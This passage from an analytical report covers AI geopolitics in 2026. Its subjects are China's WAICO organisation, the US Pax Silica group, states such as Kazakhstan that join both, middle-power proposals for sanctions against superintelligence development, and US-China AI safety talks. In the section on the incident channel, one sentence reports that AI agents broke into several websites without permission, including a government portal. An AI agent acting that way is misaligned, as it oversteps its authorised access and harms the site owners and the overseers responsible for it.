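A signature usually does not bind a state until it ratifies. China's legislature ratified the agreement in early November, before any other member. The Russian government accepted it on 18 November, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as both the date the agreement takes effect and the date of the Russian decree accepting it. The decree applies only to Russia, so the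 date does not prove that the agreement is in force for all members. WAICO was also not yet working normally. On 9 November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman was still promising to get it running, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the official summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that promotes cooperation and "global governance" on AI. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work with one another and supporting open-source software. None of these functions would require members to share models or supply chips.

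The ministry's summary leaves out the governing bodies, the budget, the number of ratifications needed and the voting rules. If WAICO decides by consensus, China can block anything it dislikes, but so can small members such as Lesotho. If it decides by majority, China could lose a vote and would then have to choose between accepting the result and keeping its own policy.

According to the summary in *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a Chinese research institute credits WAICO with a dedicated fund for training and computing infrastructure in poorer countries, and with a role in coordinating how states classify the risks of large models. The ministry's summary mentions neither. A fund of any size would make membership more valuable, because WAICO could limit the money to members.

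### What the members bring

WAICO's members add most where China is already strong and least where it is weak.

| Layer | China's position | What other members add |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals | Dominates refining | Indonesian nickel and copper, Kazakh critical minerals |
| Chip-making equipment | Growing toolmakers, no advanced lithography | Nothing comparable |
| Chip manufacturing | 7-nanometre chips in limited numbers | Malaysian packaging and testing, largely for foreign companies |
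| High-bandwidth memory | Mass production unproven | Nothing comparable |
| Electricity and data centres | Ample electricity, too few chips | Kazakh electricity, Malaysian data centres |
| Models | Nearly-frontier, many of them open-weight | Smaller national models, for example in Russia and Kazakhstan |

Kazakhstan is one of the better-equipped members. According to The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026), it has the most powerful supercomputer in its region and plans a data-centre cluster of up to one gigawatt. But The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* reports that the investment deal for the cluster, worth up to $10 billion, involves Nvidia. If the chips are American, the US government can block their export.

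Several other members have the same problem. The American chip rule of November 2026 added an export-licence requirement for advanced chips going to five countries, three of which (Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil) had signed the WAICO agreement. Washington's stated reason was the risk of smuggling. The list left out Kazakhstan, a member, and included Singapore, which had only said it was considering WAICO, so the rule doesn't show that Washington was punishing members. But it makes advanced chips harder to get in three of the larger WAICO economies, and China cannot easily make up the difference while its own developers are short of chips and memory.

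WAICO is therefore not a coalition for building frontier AI. Even if every member cooperated fully, China could not buy an advanced lithography machine or Korean stacked memory from any of them. China also exercises its power over minerals through its own export licences, so it does not need the organisation for that.

Setting standards is a more realistic purpose. Suppose 20 members agree on one safety test for AI systems in hospitals, and Chinese companies help to write it. A Chinese supplier that passes once can sell in all 20 countries, while an American competitor has to adapt to a test designed around its rivals' products. Members could also support one another in older standards bodies. The 38 founders make up about a fifth of the 194 states in the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms standards. The union approves most standards by consensus, so a fifth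 of its members can slow a proposal more easily than they can get one approved. This is inference from the functions the founders gave WAICO, since it has not yet issued a standard.

### Models, money and training

China's most effective offer is its open-weight models, which anyone can download and which do not depend on WAICO. In 2025 they already had the largest share of downloads on Hugging Face. Their customers include countries close to the United States. In September 2026 Humain, the Saudi state AI company that buys Nvidia's chips, unveiled a platform built on a Chinese open model, and the Kyoto scholar Takahiro Tsuchiya told The Korea Times that Japan would not reject cheaper Chinese models for "lower-risk applications".

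Downloaded models protect a government against a cut-off like the American one of June 2026, provided it has the chips to run them. The government may still not get later versions, because a Chinese company can stop publishing its newer models.

For China, open weights have the drawback that Olson and Zeckhauser found in collective goods. A country gets the model whether or not it joins WAICO, votes with China or buys anything Chinese. Open publication can spread Chinese technology and earn goodwill, but it is a poor reward for loyalty. Compute would be a much better reward, since China could give it to some countries and refuse it to others. Partners also ask for it. At the July conference, Prime Minister Hun Manet of Cambodia called for wider access to advanced models and computing power for developing countries, according to Caixin Global (2026).

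Most of what Xi Jinping offered at the conference was cheaper to provide. Over five years China is to give developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and to install Mazu, an AI system that warns of dangerous weather, in 30 countries. If the training places were split evenly among just WAICO's 37 other members, each would get about 27 a year, enough to staff a good government office but not to create an AI industry. The weather system may improve people's lives more than anything else he offered, and it requires no frontier model.

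China's finance reaches more countries than the organisation does. AidData, a research lab at William & Mary, an American university, found that China had provided official grants and loans for projects that use or enable AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. The leading recipients include Nigeria, Zambia, Ghana, Bangladesh, Senegal, Cameroon and Kenya. China publishes little about individual loans, so AidData usually compiles its figures project by project from official records, contracts and press reports.

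The Korea Times, which reports the count of 77 countries, gives no dollar total, no period and no rule for deciding when a project "enables" AI. A loose rule might include telecoms networks and street cameras as well as data centres, and a country counts whether it received a small grant or a large loan. The count is good evidence of how widely China is active, but weak evidence of how much AI capacity it has paid for.

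WAICO has 37 members besides China, so at least 40 of the 77 countries that had taken Chinese support have not joined. Nigeria, Ghana and Bangladesh, three of the leading recipients, are not among the signatories named so far. Either China does not make membership a condition of support, or these governments have been able to ignore the condition.

China also works through regional groups. Xi promised AI application centres with six of them, including the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the African Union, BRICS (a group of large emerging economies) and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (a security forum of China, Russia and other Eurasian states). BRICS leaders had issued a statement on AI in July 2025, but it called for the United Nations to lead on governance and gave BRICS no powers. India belongs to both BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and has signed the Pax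 Silica declaration, so neither group is likely to become a Chinese AI bloc. China avoids this problem with a new organisation that does not include India.

### Russia, the needier partner

The documented cooperation between China and Russia on AI is mostly political. At the start of 2025, the Kremlin published an order from Vladimir Putin telling his government and Sberbank, a state-controlled bank and one of Russia's main AI developers, to work more closely with China. In February 2026, he endorsed the WAICO proposal in talks with Xi, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* (2026). In May, the two leaders promised to cooperate on military uses of AI. Russia's foreign ministry has since described AI as an additional field of cooperation with Beijing. None of these steps commits China to supply Russia with chips or build a model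 with it.

Russian developers, meanwhile, use the models that Chinese companies release openly. T-Bank, a large private bank, built its T-Pro language models on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family and needed no agreement between governments to do so.

The evidence of military cooperation is weaker. Ukraine's military intelligence reported in June 2025 that the Russian V2U attack drone used an AI computer made of a Chinese circuit board and an Nvidia processor. Ukraine has an interest in drawing attention to Chinese parts, but if the report is right, Russian arms makers can obtain both Chinese and American electronics. It doesn't show that the Chinese government supplied the parts or shared any military AI.

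Russia's dependence on China in AI is a fairly safe inference, because sanctions prevent it from legally buying from Nvidia and TSMC, and it cannot make advanced chips itself. The Russian government points out that Russia is one of the few countries with its own large language models. But Natalya Kasperskaya, head of the Russian software group InfoWatch, doubts that the country's new AI law will help it catch up with the United States and China. NEWS.ru's *Россия и Китай вместе с 25 странами создали всемирный альянс по ИИ* (2026) reports her view that the law concentrates on large models when the state would do better to support applications and create demand for them.

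China's caution about helping Russia is easier to document in finance than in AI. In 2024 Chinese banks delayed or refused many Russian payments after Washington threatened sanctions against banks that financed Russia's war industry. A Chinese AI company that wants foreign chips or customers has a similar reason to be careful, and China also has few chips to spare. China's position resembles that of the Soviet Union in the 1950s, when Moscow had a needy ally and withheld its best designs. No public document gives these as Beijing's reasons.

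Russia and China may also compete inside WAICO, where China has more to offer as a supplier. Deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko told Interfax that membership should help Russia promote its technology in foreign markets. The obvious markets are the five other former Soviet republics among the original signatories. But those countries can download Chinese models for free, and Kazakhstan has proposed a "digital bridge" with China for research, technology transfer and trade.

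### Inclusive governance or Chinese influence

China's public case for WAICO begins with a reasonable complaint. Economic Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in a state newspaper, argues that AI is developing faster than its rules, that those rules are fragmented, and that developing countries are badly under-represented in making them. Membership records support the point about representation. The international network of AI testing institutes has one African founding member, Kenya, while at least 13 African states have signed the WAICO agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and told the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

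However, membership in WAICO does not yet give a country any say over frontier AI. The American developers are outside it, and its published functions do not bind the Chinese ones. When Xi promised to keep AI safe and controllable, he spoke of improving China's own laws and guidelines, which other members do not help write. Founding another body outside the UN system also fits poorly with the complaint about fragmentation, since the UN already has a network for building AI skills and plans to propose a development fund. WAICO's supporters answer that it will treat the UN as the central forum, a claim that will be easier to judge once WAICO has made some decisions.

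Critics see the organisation mainly as a way for China to gain influence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told The Korea Times that China has to court third countries to build an alternative coalition, whereas the United States already has a strong network of allies. An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW said that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries".

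The way China set up WAICO partly supports the critics. China proposed the organisation, hosts it and receives the other members' ratifications. It also has a far larger technology industry than they do. KBC puts the value of China's core AI industries at about $175 billion in 2025, while the more than 2,000 technology companies in Kazakhstan's main hub have a combined revenue of $4.9 billion. China, rather than WAICO, has promised the training places, weather systems and regional centres, so a government that wants more of them has to stay on good terms with Beijing. Despite its treaty, the Chinese coalition is therefore as much a hub-and-spoke structure as the American one.

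But this kind of influence falls well short of control. WAICO has no published power to punish a member, and Kazakhstan signed when it already had a deal with Nvidia. China has gained an audience and perhaps some votes without giving much, and the members have given up very little in return. Most of them would have little reason to leave or to make sacrifices for China.

The interests of China and the other members could diverge over open-weight models. If the best Chinese models became useful for serious cyber-attacks, Beijing might want to stop publishing them, but poorer members would then lose their cheapest access to advanced AI. China could currently make that decision without consulting the other members.

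## States that join both sides or try to form a third

Most governments would rather not choose between an American and a Chinese coalition. Many hedge by buying American chips, downloading Chinese models and signing documents from both sides. A few have tried to organise a third group that depends on neither. Hedging has been easy so far because neither coalition requires much of its members. Building a third group would be far more expensive, and no government has yet offered funding comparable to what a frontier developer spends.

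### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan is the only country known to belong to both Pax Silica and WAICO. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 25 June 2026. Kazakhstan signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July.

Kazakhstan wants to sell more than raw materials. Oil makes up about half of its exports, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. The Kazakh government's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists what Madiyev hoped to get from the American group: investment, technology transfer, and help with processing minerals at home and making parts for batteries and semiconductors.

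In return, Kazakhstan can offer energy and metals. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) reports that the country mined about 40 per cent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 per cent of what American reactor operators received, second only to Canada. A Kazakh mining group also plans to produce 15 tonnes a year of gallium, a chip-making metal whose export China restricts.

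Kazakhstan relies on the United States mainly for chips. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200, and the first started late because the country had to wait for an American export licence. The American developer Firebird is to build a much larger site at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining city with its own power stations. Madiyev expects it to cost $10 billion and run 100,000 Nvidia processors, and he plans to open the first 186 megawatts in 2027. The two main Kazakh-language models also build on parameters published by the American company Meta.

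WAICO, by contrast, offered a part in writing the rules. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the Shanghai conference that no country should remain only a consumer of AI. He sat beside Xi Jinping and spoke second, before the UN Secretary-General, which RUSI takes as a sign of how much China valued his attendance. Kazakhstan also had to consider Chinese direct investment, which reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, according to local officials cited by The Korea Times.

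Joining both groups fit Kazakhstan's usual foreign policy. The country borders Russia and China, and since independence it has kept working relations with both and with the West. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told The Korea Times that "everyone is hedging" but that her country was in a "very precarious spot".

### The draft letter

On 14 August 2026 Reuters reported, in an article carried by The Jerusalem Post, that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 governments that had signed the American AI Opportunity Statement in June. The draft, which does not name China, calls signing the Pax Silica Declaration a commitment that "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An American official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that "you can't have it both ways".

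No public report up to late November 2026 shows that Washington sent the letter or that any government received it. The draft had no date, and Reuters could not find out when officials meant to send it or whether they would change it first. The State Department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents".

The department later told The Korea Times that Pax Silica's trusted partners must not be "substantively engaging" in projects that promote a rival vision of AI. This is softer than the draft, which would require Kazakhstan to leave WAICO. Under the public wording, Kazakhstan could remain a member and argue that it does very little there.

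Kazakhstan did not respond publicly to the leak, but it kept working with China. Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) reports that on 18 August, four days after the report of the leak, the two countries' academies of sciences agreed to develop an AI platform for research. They are also working on AI models for managing water. Uzbekistan, which has signed the WAICO agreement and wants closer ties with American AI companies, spoke more openly. Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to its president, said on 24 August that American companies had the most advanced chips and models, that China's open models were much cheaper, and that "we would like to have access to both".

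The United States has not visibly punished Kazakhstan either. On 2 October, Firebird and its Kazakh partners signed an initial agreement to build the data centre. When Secretary of State Marco Rubio met Kazakhstan's foreign minister in Samarkand that autumn, he confirmed American interest in the country's digital infrastructure, energy and natural resources, according to *Foreign media on Kazakhstan*, a press review by the Kazakh news agency Qazinform. The chip rule of November 2026 put no special licence requirement on Kazakhstan. After that month's summit in Shenzhen, *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, still counted the country in both groups.

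Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, a second Pax Silica document that the United States and nine partners signed on 15 November. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints the full text. The signatories agree on a broad definition of sensitive technologies, call protecting them a "shared endeavor" and plan five working groups. Kazakhstan's absence proves little, because more than half of Pax Silica's members, including Sweden and Germany, did not sign. The declaration could still be the start of an inner circle that excludes states with ties to China, but it has no clause about membership of rival organisations.

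### India, Indonesia and Singapore

India has signed both the Pax Silica and San Francisco declarations but has not joined WAICO. India and China both belong to BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, but they dispute their border, and India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps after their soldiers fought there in 2020. India therefore hedges mainly by building its own capacity. By the end of 2025, a government programme worth about $1.2 billion had given Indian researchers and companies subsidised access to some 38,000 AI processors. India would lose little if Washington demanded that members stay out of WAICO, but it would object to a demand that it leave BRICS.

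Indonesia started on the other side, as a founding member of WAICO. It has not joined Pax Silica, although it has the nickel and copper the American group seeks. Mari Pangestu, the vice chair of its National Economic Council, said that Indonesia should be able to belong to both groups "and choose the best system". The American chip rule of November requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, so the country already faces some of the disadvantages of being outside Washington's trusted circle, and threatening to exclude it would add little pressure.

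Singapore has the most to lose from being forced to choose between the United States and China, because its economy depends on connecting companies from around the world. It wants American and Chinese AI systems to work together. It was a founding signatory of Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration, but has also said it is considering joining WAICO. Days after the San Francisco signing, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong met Chinese leaders and spoke of practical cooperation on AI in healthcare and manufacturing, according to The Standard.

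| Country | American group | Chinese group | What it hedges against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Pax Silica | WAICO | Dependence on any one neighbour or supplier |
| India | Pax Silica, San Francisco Declaration | Not a member | Dependence on American technology, Chinese power |
| Indonesia | Not a member | WAICO | Losing cheap models or advanced chips |
| Singapore | Pax Silica, San Francisco Declaration | Considering membership | A split between the two technology systems |

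Closer allies also hedge, but more mildly. Australia signed the San Francisco Declaration and within days agreed to hold talks with China on AI safety and governance. The European Union has not signed. It wants to be sure that accepting an American definition of sensitive technologies would not limit its freedom to regulate, according to The Irish Times' *Trump arrives to protests in the Philippines* (2026). An Emirati official described the UAE's goal as "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners" in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026).

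Partners may also change sides after an election. In the Philippines, critics fear that Pax Silica's industrial zone ties the country too closely to Washington. The zone would also use about three times the area's dry-season water supply. The front-runner for the presidency in 2028 is Vice-President Sara Duterte, whose father moved the country towards China when he was president.

### What would make a choice enforceable

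Washington would first need a test of loyalty. Membership of WAICO is easy to check but a poor measure of what worries American officials. A government could stay out of WAICO and still run its ministries on Chinese models, or join and only attend meetings. "Substantive" engagement is closer to their concern, but applying that test would require judgments such as whether a joint model for managing rivers counts.

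It would also have to threaten something that the partner values. Expulsion from Pax Silica would mean losing access to shared investment projects, most of which don't exist yet. Chip licences are worth much more. Suppose Kazakhstan thinks that staying in WAICO carries a 5 per cent chance of losing the $10 billion data centre, an expected loss of $500 million. If leaving WAICO made China cut its investment by a fifth, Kazakhstan would lose about $560 million every year, so it should stay. If the chance of losing the data centre rose to 50 per cent, the expected loss would be $5 billion, equal to about nine years of lost Chinese investment, and leaving might be the better choice, but an unsent letter does not raise the chance by much.

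These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows whether China would retaliate at all. But they show why a vague warning can fail to change a hedging state's position when a licence refusal might. A refusal would also hurt the United States by taking business from Nvidia and annoying a country that supplies more than a quarter of the uranium used in US reactors.

Britain's treatment of Huawei is the best precedent. American officials spent 2019 urging Britain to keep the Chinese company out of its 5G mobile networks and warned that intelligence sharing could suffer. In January 2020 Britain, one of America's closest allies, let Huawei in anyway, with limits. In May the United States cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology, which changed the equipment Britain would be buying. British security officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for it, and in July the government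 banned new purchases.

Similar pressure would work less well against open-weight Chinese models that partners have already downloaded. Washington could forbid their use in data centres that contain American chips, but it would need to inspect the software in each data centre to enforce the ban.

A demand for loyalty also has to be consistent. The United States lets Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, so Kazakhstan can ask why a seat in a Chinese organisation is worse. The demand also has to last. Ian Bremmer, who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, calls Pax Silica overdue in GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), but he doubts that governments should bet on Trump policies that may not outlast him. A country that permanently gives up its Chinese ties in exchange for one administration's promise faces Fearon's commitment problem, because a later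 administration could break that promise.

Washington can more easily enforce conditions on a particular project. It can require a data centre to keep out Chinese equipment and identify its customers, and it can license the chips in batches so that an operator that breaks the terms risks losing later ones. G42 removed its Chinese equipment on terms like these. The working groups planned in San Francisco could turn such conditions into a common standard, which would restrict what partners do with American technology but still let them sign any agreement they like in Shanghai.

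### Building AI without the two leading powers

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, made the best-known case for a third group at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He argued that middle powers negotiate from weakness when each deals with a dominant state alone, and that they then compete to be the most accommodating. He wanted them to form different coalitions for different problems. On AI, he said that Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the giant American cloud companies).

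Germany is Canada's main partner in building an alliance of middle powers. In February 2026 their digital ministers signed a declaration of intent on AI and launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance, which covers computing infrastructure, research and talent. The declaration creates no legal duty, and an alliance of two countries is small. The two countries have complementary strengths, since Canada has well-known AI researchers and plenty of hydroelectric power, while Germany has a large industrial economy that could use AI models. But neither controls a major chokepoint in chip production.

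Also in 2026, a deal between Toronto-based Cohere and the German company Aleph Alpha gave this partnership a business to build on. Both companies sell AI to firms and governments that want control over their data. By 2024, Aleph Alpha had given up competing with the largest American models and turned to helping customers use AI, so the deal adds customers more than research strength.

The combined business also has American partners. Nvidia has invested in Cohere. When Canada gave Cohere 240 million Canadian dollars for computing power in 2024, the company chose a data centre in Canada run by CoreWeave, an American cloud company. That may be a sensible way to get computing power quickly, but it would not protect Cohere if the United States restricted chips or cloud services.

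*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a proposal led by researchers at KAIST, a South Korean science university, argues that middle powers could together develop advanced AI that none of them could afford alone. South Korea makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, so it would be a valuable member of any such group and would have more to bargain with than Canada or Germany.

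Kazakhstan's data centre, at $10 billion for 100,000 processors, gives a rough idea of what a shared cluster would cost. Five countries could split that at $2 billion each, which any of the larger middle powers could afford. The $10 billion total is about 60 times Canada's grant to Cohere, but private investors put nearly 30 times that total into American AI companies in 2025 alone.

If costs keep growing at the rate Woodward and Rogoyski estimated, a group that spent $10 billion on a cluster would have to spend between $40 billion and about $120 billion on an equivalent one two years later to keep the same position relative to the frontier. Parliaments would have to approve that increase before seeing much return on the first cluster.

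The European Union is the closest existing example of a third bloc, since it already has a common budget, laws and courts. In 2025 it announced €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Together, the five would hold about as many chips as the UAE hoped to import in one year. European countries also competed to host them, much as they had for chip factories.

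Members of a joint developer would find it harder to agree on access to its models and on voting rights than on its location. If the developer published its models, each member would have an incentive to let the others pay for them. If it kept them private, it would have to decide which members' companies could use them and whether one government could block a release that the others wanted. The largest contributor would worry about equal votes, but votes in proportion to funding would make the smaller members dependent on a new leader.

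Airbus shows that such a project can succeed eventually. France and Germany founded it in 1970 because no European aircraft maker could match Boeing alone, and Britain and Spain joined later. In 2003 it delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time. But an airliner design can sell for decades, so Airbus could recover its costs while it was still behind. An AI model that is a year behind may already be competing with a better one that is free to download.

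The strongest reason to doubt that middle powers need their own frontier project is that Chinese developers already publish models that trail the best American ones by months. The case for building one therefore rests on insurance against losing access to foreign models, and events in 2026 strengthened it. In June, the United States cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models. By August, Beijing was considering restrictions on foreign access to some of China's leading models, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. If both sources closed, countries with no developers of their own would be left with models that slowly went out of date.

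A smaller group could get insurance without a frontier model by maintaining the best available open-weight models, keeping enough chips to run them, and employing people who could retrain them. The United States can restrict the sale of those chips through its rules on American technology. A middle-power group could therefore start its project only with US permission, unless the Netherlands and South Korea were willing to use their own chokepoints in the supply chain to get the chips.

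### Threatening sanctions against superintelligence

Another proposal would use those chokepoints to stop a technology rather than acquire it. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) comes from staff at ControlAI and Conjecture, the organisations behind the three doctrines described earlier. It argues that middle powers lose whether a superpower controls superintelligence or loses control of it, so they should not wait for the United States and China to agree on a restraint pact.

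Under the proposed agreement, members would forbid dangerous AI development at home and accept compliance checks. They would also commit to deterring anyone else, including superpowers, from pursuing it. Members would restrict trade with countries outside the agreement, particularly in goods needed for AI. Each new member would make those restrictions more painful for the remaining outsiders and give them more reason to join. If a state continued towards superintelligence, members would impose increasingly severe economic sanctions.

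The growth mechanism reverses the free-rider problem in Barrett's treaties, because outsiders would lose trade by staying out. But it is weakest at the start. If the first members had 5 per cent of world trade, cutting trade with everybody else would hurt them far more than it hurt any outsider. The founders would therefore need to include several large economies or states that control chokepoints, and these have the most to lose from a quarrel with Washington.

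Whether members would carry out the threat of sanctions depends on how seriously they take the danger. Suppose sanctions would cost a country 5 per cent of a year's national income, and that it values avoiding an AI catastrophe at 20 years of income. Sanctions are then worth imposing if they reduce the chance of catastrophe by more than a quarter of a percentage point. A government that puts the risk at 10 per cent might well think they would, but one that puts it at 0.1 per cent could not, because even removing the whole risk would not justify the cost.

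That calculation unrealistically assumes that the target does not retaliate. Canada sent about three quarters of its goods exports to the United States in 2024. South Korea, Japan and Taiwan depend on American forces for protection from their neighbours. Chip sanctions would achieve little without Taiwan's help, yet Taiwan is probably the chokepoint holder least able to defy the United States. Members might find it easier to sanction China, but that would slow only China and give the United States a reason to keep racing.

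The Netherlands could act without Taiwan by stopping ASML's exports. Machines already installed would keep running and American data centres would keep the chips they had, so the pressure would build over several years. ASML could disrupt chip production sooner if it also stopped servicing its machines. Several years might be too long if superintelligence seemed close, but governments would find it hard to justify the damage to their own economies if it seemed distant.

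Europe's experience with economic threats is mildly discouraging. Since 2023 the EU has had a law that lets it respond to economic pressure by restricting trade, investment and public contracts. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs against eight European countries over Greenland, and some leaders called for the EU to use the law. The EU had not done so when Trump dropped the threat four days later. The possibility of retaliation may have influenced him, but his threat was public and named the countries. Governments responding to a secret training run would have much more to argue about, starting with whether it was really aimed at superintelligence.

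The proposal is more credible as a way for middle powers to gain influence before a crisis. They could agree on what to monitor, prepare export rules and tell both superpowers that they would join a restraint pact. They would then be using their chokepoints to support a US-China agreement, and a Dutch government would not have to start an economic war with its main protector.

### Dependence, trust and keeping a choice open

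Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment objects that efforts at technological sovereignty can leave middle powers on the periphery. A country that spends its money on a second-rate copy of an American system still lacks the best AI, and has less left to spend on becoming useful to those who make it. He and his colleague Sam Winter-Levy told The Korea Times that countries such as Britain and Germany may need to align with the United States to get data centres and chip deals. They also admit that these countries' access "depends on the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing".

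Jacob Helberg, the official who designed Pax Silica, takes the first part of this argument much further. *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (Helberg, 2026) compares a country that rebuilds existing AI technology to a company that enters a crowded market with a copy of another company's product. In his view, trying to own every layer is the surest way to stay a generation behind. He has an obvious interest in selling American technology, and he published the essay in June 2026, the month of the cut-off. His economic argument is still a good one against duplicating the whole chain, but it is much weaker against keeping a reserve, just as cheap imported gas is no reason not to store some.

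Researchers at the Brookings Institution have argued for preserving the ability to choose among suppliers, a more modest goal than self-sufficiency. A government can buy American services while writing its software so that it can switch models, keeping its data portable, and paying for some computing power at home. This costs more than relying on one supplier but much less than a frontier project. The government also does not have to predict which country's AI will turn out best.

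Leicht is more convincing about countries with a scarce skill or product. South Korea gains more from being hard to replace in memory chips than it would from a mediocre national chatbot. The Brookings approach suits the larger group of countries that have neither and mainly buy AI from others. The two approaches also complement each other, because a supplier can bargain harder if its hospitals and ministries could keep working after a sudden loss of access.

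Public opinion gives allied governments some reason to want a backup to their alliance with the United States. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries outside the United States between January and April 2025. In the median country, 34 per cent had confidence in Trump to do the right thing in world affairs. More than half of Canadians named the United States as their country's most important ally, and more than half also named it as the greatest threat.

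Pew also found that, across those 24 countries and the United States, a median of 37 per cent trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53 per cent for the European Union and 27 per cent for China. Distrust of the United States thus did not make China the preferred alternative, although newer Pew results mentioned by The Korea Times show people in middle-income countries viewing China more favourably on AI and its regulation.

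The 2025 survey predates Trump's threats over Greenland and the cut-off of June 2026, so it doesn't capture how allies reacted to either. It also measured public opinion, which governments often set aside when security is at stake. Most Japanese and South Koreans lacked confidence in Trump, yet both countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration that December. Distrust is more likely to affect decisions that voters notice and that can wait, such as which company runs a health service's AI, than decisions about how to defend a country with a hostile neighbour.

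## Agreements between the United States and China

Middle powers can press for a restraint pact, but only the United States and China could make one that limits the leading models, because their companies build those models. The two governments have talked about AI risks on and off since 2024. By late November 2026 they had agreed to keep talking, to alert each other to serious AI incidents, and to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands, but they had not agreed to limit the AI built in either country.

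### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had used earlier climate talks, while the American delegation treated them as a way to manage a security risk. The National Security Council and the State Department led that delegation.

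That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that China's official summary included the same statement. The promise was easy to make because neither government had to give anything up or let anyone inspect its weapons.

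No official AI talks followed for more than two years, a gap that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls remarkable in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue between their governments (Zhu, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, 2026). They signed nothing on AI at that summit, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

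The new dialogue first met in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) named Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as its American leader. After the summit, the White House published a fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. It also said the two countries had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence", for AI, but China's official English report of the next summit still called it artificial intelligence.

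Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A fourth meeting is due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs and the trade truce are the main issues left over from Shenzhen.

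### What both governments have confirmed

American officials have claimed more than Chinese officials have confirmed. The incident channel is the firmest result of 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Beijing did not immediately comment when the White House announced the channel, but that both governments confirmed it the next day, along with faster work on military crisis communications.

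Neither side has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what they would tell each other, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could help after incidents like those in 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into several websites without permission, including an Australian government portal. If an agent like that got into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for an American attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But Washington could explain only what the developer had noticed and reported, and the explanation would help only if Beijing believed it.

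The talks on guardrails are vaguer. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that having guardrails was good. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The two statements are compatible, but neither includes a specific guardrail.

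Bessent made the biggest claim, telling CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself would violate the first version but not the last, as long as a person had ordered the ship into battle.

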